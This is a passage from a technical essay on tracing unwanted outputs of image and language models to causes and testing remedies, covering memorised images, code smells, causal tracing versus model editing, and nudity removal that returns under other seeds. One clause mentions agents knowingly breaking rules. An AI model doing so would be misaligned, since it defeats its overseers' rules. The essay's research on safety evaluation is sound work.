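Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same process, so tracing a copied image to a trigger token can be compatible with tracing it to an attention head. Training fits the weights closely to a picture and its caption. When a user enters that caption, CLIP carries information from the trigger words into the end token and the padding, and attention heads in the early layers respond to it. The network's first estimate may already resemble the training picture, and guidance then pushes the sampler towards it.

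Two disagreements remain. Wen and colleagues consider the starting noise irrelevant for prompts that trigger copying, while Han and colleagues find that it matters. The second is whether a small set of weights is responsible for a copied image or only for one way of producing it.

Researchers could address the first disagreement with a crossed experiment that runs 100 prompts with the same 100 starting arrays, using DDIM so that no other noise enters. They would repeat the grid with guidance from the first step, guidance that begins later, and no guidance. The prompts should include some that produce copies only with certain seeds, since leaving these out would hide the effect of the noise.

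If the prompt alone determines whether a copy appears, each prompt will produce copies with nearly every noise array or with none. If some arrays are generally safer, they will produce no copies under many prompts. If the attraction-basin account is right, the safe arrays will differ from prompt to prompt, and the noise will matter most when guidance begins partway through generation.

To test the role of the weights as well, researchers could adapt a method that Lian and colleagues used for another purpose. They induced copying by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 2,500 captioned photographs. If researchers did this twice, leaving out one half of the photographs the first time and the other half the second, only one of the two models would be trained on each photograph. Comparing their outputs for the same caption and starting array would then show how much of the similarity to the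 photograph comes from training on it, and how much from a caption that allows only one kind of picture.

Combining 100 prompts, 100 arrays, three guidance schedules and two models gives 60,000 pictures. The fastest remedy in Lian and colleagues' comparison took about 2.2 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. At that speed, generating them all would take about a day and a half, plus training time.

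Researchers would need a different test to settle the disagreement about the weights. They would select neurons or heads using one input that produces a picture, suppress only those, and then try other inputs that produce the same picture. If the copies disappear for all of the inputs, the selected part is responsible for the picture. If they disappear only for the first input, the selected part was one of several routes to the picture, as *Finding Dori* suggests for the two pruning methods.

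## Whether the diagnosed cause predicts the remedy that works

A remedy for an unwanted output may not work best where the cause lies, though that expectation is usually why people diagnose the cause. When models copied images, changes to the prompt, the noise, the guidance and the attention each removed most of the copying. GPT-5.5 also produced more goblins than its predecessor, even without the Nerdy prompt.

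Each kind of diagnosis suggests a remedy. If a fault appears much more often with one prompt than with others, whatever the random draws, a developer can rewrite the instructions or check users' inputs for the trigger. If the fault follows the noise across many prompts, she can reject that noise, change the sampler's settings, or generate several outputs and keep a good one. If it needs a particular combination of prompt and noise, she can choose the noise separately for each prompt or change how the two combine, for instance by lowering the guidance scale. If it appears with nearly every prompt and draw, she will probably have to retrain or edit the network. For agents, the remedy also depends on whether the model was confused or recognized that it was breaking the rules.

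### Choosing a remedy from a crossed table

In this invented example, an image model keeps adding goblins to its pictures. A developer runs each of four captions with the same five arrays of starting noise, using DDIM so that each pairing of caption and noise always gives the same picture.

| Caption | Array 1 | Array 2 | Array 3 | Array 4 | Array 5 | Goblin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer at her desk | goblin | goblin | – | – | – | 40% |
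| Cook in a kitchen | goblin | – | goblin | – | – | 40% |
| Gardener in her shed | goblin | goblin | goblin | goblin | – | 80% |
| Couple on a beach | goblin | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| Goblin rate | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 45% |

The captions account for 19% of the variance, the arrays for 44% and their interaction for 36%. If these captions and arrays are typical, the developer can predict how many goblins each remedy would leave:

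| Remedy | Predicted goblin rate |
|---|---|
| Reword the gardener caption so that it does as well as the average of the others | 33% |
| Reject arrays like array 1 | 31% |
| Do both | 17% |
| Generate two pictures and keep one without a goblin, if there is one | 25% |
| Generate three pictures and do the same | 16% |
| Always use array 5 | 0% |

The arrays account for more than twice as much variance as the captions, but rejecting the worst array lowers the rate by only two points more than rewording the worst caption. We therefore can't rely on shares of variance to rank the remedies, because each remedy removes only the worst array or caption and leaves the variation among the others unchanged.

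With two pictures, the remedy fails when both contain a goblin. Squaring each caption's rate gives the chance of this, which is 64% for the gardener, 4% for the beach and 25% on average over the four captions. Squaring the overall rate of 45% would give 20%, which is too low because a second picture for the gardener caption usually contains a goblin too.

Always using array 5 gave clean pictures for all four captions, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of unwanted pictures of up to 53%.

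If the company writes the captions, the best choice is probably to reword the gardener caption and reject arrays like array 1, which requires no extra pictures. If users write the captions, generating three pictures does about as well but takes three times the computation. The table doesn't show what retraining would achieve, because the weights were the same in all 20 pictures.

The developer also picked the worst caption and the worst array after seeing the results, so the true rate after both changes is probably somewhat above 17%. She should check this with new captions and new arrays. If the rate is near 40%, either the diagnosis was wrong or the remedy did not remove the cause she found.

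### Flawed code from language models

Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) similarly compared estimated causes with a tested remedy in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*. They studied "code smells", which are patterns that make code harder to read or maintain even if it runs. They took 500 examples of each of 41 kinds of smell from public Python programs.

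For a flawed stretch of code from token $i$ to token $j$, their score is the average probability that the model gives to each token after the preceding ones:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{j-i+1}\sum_{k=i}^{j} P(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

The researchers used the median instead of the average to estimate causes. They took a score of 0.5 or more as a sign that the model is likely to write the flaw. For 31 of the 41 kinds of flaw, the score hardly changed when they rewrote the code without changing what it does.

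They then varied the decoding strategy, model size, architecture and prompt, one at a time. The table gives some of the estimated effects on the score, where a negative number means the flaw became less likely.

| What changed | Compared with | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding (five strategies) | always taking the likeliest token | spaces at the end of a line | +0.15 to +0.28 |
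| | | unnecessary call to a special method | −0.14 to 0 |
| Model size (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) | 0.5 billion | several statements on one line | +0.28 to +0.42 |
| Architecture (three models) | CodeLlama | missing newline at the end | −0.25 to −0.55 |
| | | several statements on one line | +0.06 to +0.18 |
| Prompt (three versions) | the code alone | missing newline at the end | −0.50 to −0.52 |
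| | | unused import | −0.11 to −0.12 |
| | | several statements on one line | +0.10 to +0.15 |

Velasco and colleagues conclude that architecture and prompt wording matter most and model size matters little. Their figures for size are hard to reconcile with this, since the largest model scored higher than the smallest on nine of the ten flaws listed. They also include putting several statements on one line among the flaws that better prompts reduced, but the estimates show an increase.

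Part of the difficulty is that the score reflects the probability a model gives to flawed code, not how often it writes such code. To test size, architecture and prompt, the researchers scored existing code. A larger model may give the flawed parts a higher probability only because it predicts real code better. To test decoding, they scored only flaws that appeared in newly generated code, so a strategy that halved the number of flaws could show no effect if the model gave the remaining ones the same probability. They also adjusted for features such as code length, which the decoding strategy can change, so the adjustment may have removed part of the strategy's effect.

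The tested remedy was a prompt instructing CodeLlama to avoid one named flaw. The test used 500 new examples of each of three flaws.

| Flaw | Estimated effect of the earlier prompts | Median score without the remedy | Median score with the remedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing newline at the end | −0.50 to −0.52 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Overly broad exception | −0.05 to −0.15 | 0.80 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
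| Unused import | −0.11 to −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.23 | −0.29 |

The flaw with by far the largest estimated effect improved the least. The estimates and the improvements need not match exactly, because the new prompt differed from the earlier ones and a change in the median is not the same as an average effect. But anyone who used the estimates to decide which flaw to tackle first would have chosen the wrong one.

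The diagnosis was right that prompts can lower the score, but it doesn't explain why they do. In the earlier experiment, the instruction to complete the code alone lowered the score for a missing newline by 0.50, and a long list of good practices lowered it by 0.52. Almost all of the list's effect must therefore come from something other than its advice about quality. The researchers did not test a change of architecture as a remedy, so we can't tell whether it would have worked better than the prompt.

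### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against matching the remedy to the cause. It studies causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to look for the layers where a language model holds a fact. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the network's representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the lost probability each group recovers.

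Editing methods had relied on such tracing results. ROME, a well-known example, changes a fact by rewriting weights in a single layer. In GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, it edits layer 6 by default because the average tracing results suggested that facts are stored in the early layers. But results varied widely between facts, and many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

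If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds more of the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at several layers to make the model give a false answer, and scored the edit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

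Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Other editing methods give a fairer test. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

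Knowing a fact's location made no practical difference to erasing or strengthening it, two of the five kinds of edit, though it might seem more useful there than for inserting a false fact. Tracing was most informative when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which closely copies the tracing procedure. Even then, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

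Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there. They still think that causal tracing reveals where a network carries information, but they object to using it to decide where to edit. They also warn that their results come from short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

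### Located parts against random parts

One reply is that whole layers are too coarse a unit for locating facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) locates facts in individual neurons and reports that its edits are more successful and damage similar facts less than edits based on causal tracing, though they make the model's output somewhat less fluent. This suggests that locating facts better can help, but it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing could pick the right layer to edit.

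Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same assumption on truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a language model, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting the activations of those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and, as a control, applied the same kind of shift to 16 randomly chosen heads. Shifting the located heads worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and shifting the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

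They then replaced the simple shift with the best edit they could find for each set of heads by training on pairs of true and false answers. Editing either the located heads or the random ones now worked about as well as training across all the heads. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as training across all the heads, and none of those five heads had stood out in the probes.

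Lian and colleagues, working on copied images, found that weakening the heads they had located removed much more copying than weakening random heads. Their simple edit could only reduce what a head was already doing, whereas training can give a head something new to do, so the location matters less. This difference helps to reconcile the results, and it suggests that a good diagnosis is most useful for simple remedies, such as switching a part off. However, Wang and Veitch located heads with probes, which find correlations, so their experiment is a weaker test of locations found by intervention.

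Retraining can also make a diagnosis out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the parts of two language models that mattered for a task while they trained the models further. For each connection $e$ between components, they measured its causal effect $I_e$ by patching, before and after training, and added up the changes:

$$CD = \sum_{e} \left| I_e^{\text{before}} - I_e^{\text{after}} \right|$$

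The important connections moved substantially, even for tasks the models already did well. Those in the attention layers moved more than those in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately and seem to store much of the factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues think that locating a component and training only that part has looked successful mainly because researchers tried it on factual tasks, which depend on the more stable MLP layers.

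Suppose a few attention heads in ChatGPT make it produce goblins in response to a playful prompt. If OpenAI trains only those heads and freezes the rest of the network, it may miss a better fix elsewhere in the network. But even if other parts change when the whole network is trained, that alone doesn't show that training only the heads gives worse results.

*From Latents to Wires* (2026) cites several studies in which broad training suppressed a behaviour without removing it, and argues for locating the relevant part of the network and blocking it instead. For copied images, however, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that retraining all the weights worked better than pruning the located ones. Their retraining used many of the inputs that still triggered copies, which may matter more than how many weights they changed.

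### Concepts that return with other noise

Retraining an image model to remove a concept can look successful and still fail. Developers retrain the model so that prompts that used to produce unwanted content produce something harmless. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested the removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 prompts, first with one fixed seed for each prompt and then with 20 others.

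After removal with ESD, a standard method, 28 of the 200 pictures with the fixed seeds still contained nudity (14%), as did 510 of the 4,000 pictures with other seeds (12.8%). The small test gave a good estimate of the average rate, but it could not show which prompts were safe. Prompts that passed with their fixed seed still produced nudity in 7% of the pictures with other seeds. The total of 510 implies that prompts that failed with their fixed seed also failed with roughly half of the other seeds. The prompts therefore differed greatly in how often they failed, but for many of them the outcome still depended on the seed.

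The paper also reports that the concept returned in up to 55% of pictures for prompts that had seemed safe. That figure comes from a method that had barely reduced nudity, from 85% of all pictures with the original model to 81%.

The researchers blame the way these methods train. They generate practice pictures from random starting noise and give each the same weight. Once most arrays no longer produce the concept, most of the updates do little about the few that still do. Their remedy generates 20 pictures at each step and has a classifier estimate the probability $A_i$ that picture $i$ shows the concept. Each picture then gets the weight

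$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} A_j + \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero when no picture shows the concept. The method trains on the four pictures with the largest weights. If two pictures score 0.9 and the other 18 score 0.01, the average is 0.099, so the two bad pictures get a weight of about 9 and the rest about 0.1.

Apart from discarding the low-scoring pictures, this is equivalent to drawing the starting noise $x_T$ from a distribution that favours the arrays that still cause trouble:

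$$U(x_T \mid c) \propto \mathcal{N}(x_T; 0, I)\; A(x_T, c)$$

The first factor is the usual Gaussian density and the second is the classifier's score for prompt $c$. This changes the noise only during training, and users can still generate pictures from any noise array. The remedy changed the network's weights even though the diagnosis concerned the noise.

The table shows the results of adding this to four removal methods. A classifier other than the one used in training judged the 4,000 pictures, and people judged 2,000 pictures for each version.

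| Removal method | Failures, by classifier | Failures after passing with the fixed seed | Failures, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% to 5.0% | 7% to 2% | 24.0% to 2.8% |
| ACE | 12.3% to 1.5% | 4% to 0.5% | 24.6% to 1.2% |
| EAP | 28.6% to 16.0% | 25% to 10% | 37.0% to 18.6% |
| RECELER | 17.3% to 8.2% | 12% to 6% | 33.0% to 21.8% |

People found more failures than the classifier did in most versions, so the classifier's rates may be too low. But both people and the classifier found fewer failures after the new training in every case. The improvement was smaller on newer models. Failures fell from 31% to 23% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 25% to 18% on FLUX.1, with one removal method tested on each.

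The new training also did less damage to other content. When the target was an artistic style, removal worked as well as before or better, and the models kept more of their ability to produce other styles. When the target was an object, three of the four methods removed it less completely, by at most 1.1 percentage points, but all four produced other objects more reliably. The main drawbacks were longer training, which took four to eight hours in total instead of three to five, and a slight loss of general image quality for some methods.

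These results support the diagnosis, but the new training also differs from the old in using a classifier's feedback. The researchers tested how much this feedback matters by distorting the pictures the classifier saw. The heaviest distortion lowered its average confidence from 0.77 to 0.25, and failures with ACE rose from 60 to 254 of 4,000, still well below the 491 with ordinary training. Removal therefore worked better when the classifier could identify the bad arrays more reliably, as the diagnosis predicts. Shuffling the scores among the arrays would be a sharper test, because the training would keep the same weights but lose the information about which arrays caused the failures.

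### Testing a remedy

A remedy should work on prompts that nobody used to find the cause. Hase and colleagues check this by applying their rewrite score to paraphrases of the original prompt. Paraphrases are a mild test, since the pruned image models in Kowalczuk and colleagues' experiment passed with the original captions but failed with unusual inputs. If OpenAI thinks its remedy has stopped goblins from appearing in answers about crashing programs, it should also test it on requests for recipes and travel advice.

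A remedy should also work with new random draws. For a fixed number of outputs, testing 4,000 prompts once each gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than testing 200 prompts 20 times each, because prompts differ in how often they fail. But finding the prompts that fail only occasionally requires repeated draws. A prompt with a 7% failure rate passes a test with one draw 93% of the time and a test with 20 draws only 23% of the time.

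Behaviour elsewhere should stay the same. Suppose an edit makes a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Hase and colleagues would then check a similar subject that the edit should not affect, such as another Spanish university, using

$$\text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

where $p$ is the probability of "Sweden" for that other university. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the score is 0.71, where 1 means no change. Ravfogel and colleagues found that even narrow edits changed text on unrelated subjects, so a test should include distant topics as well as close ones. In the nudity experiment, a method called SalUn left failures in only 2.2% of pictures, fewer than any other standard method, but it had the worst image quality and the poorest match to the prompt. A goblin remedy that stops ChatGPT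 from discussing folklore would have the same fault.

A remedy based on the diagnosis should work better than one chosen without it. To test an edit inside the network, researchers should compare it with edits to random parts, using the same method and amount of training. To test a change to the prompt, they should compare it with adding neutral text of similar length. If OpenAI had traced the goblins to a few attention heads, it could compare weakening those heads with weakening random ones, and also with a plain instruction not to mention goblins.

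If intervening on the located heads works and intervening on random ones doesn't, the diagnosis was useful for predicting the remedy. If both work equally well, OpenAI has a remedy but no evidence that it found the cause. If the plain instruction works as well with fewer side effects, the company can use that, even if the diagnosis is correct. It should repeat the tests after the next round of training, since training may change which parts of the network matter.
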